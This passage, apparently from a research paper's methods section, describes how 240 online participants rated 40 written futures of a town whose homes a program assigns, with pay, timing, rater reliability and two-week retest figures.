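> The 40 futures, each about 600 words long, describe a town where a program assigns homes. We recruited 253 US adults online and removed 13 who failed a question about the town's rules. The other 240 each read six complete futures, chosen at random, and rated how good it would be to live there, from 1 to 5. They took a median of 20 minutes, and we paid them $5 each. Each future received 36 ratings, none of them from a model. The reliability (intraclass correlation) was 0.10 for one rater and 0.80 for the average of 36. Sixty people rated the same futures again two weeks later. Their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.6, so a large part of the disagreement between raters was lasting. The appendix contains the futures, the instructions and every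 rating.
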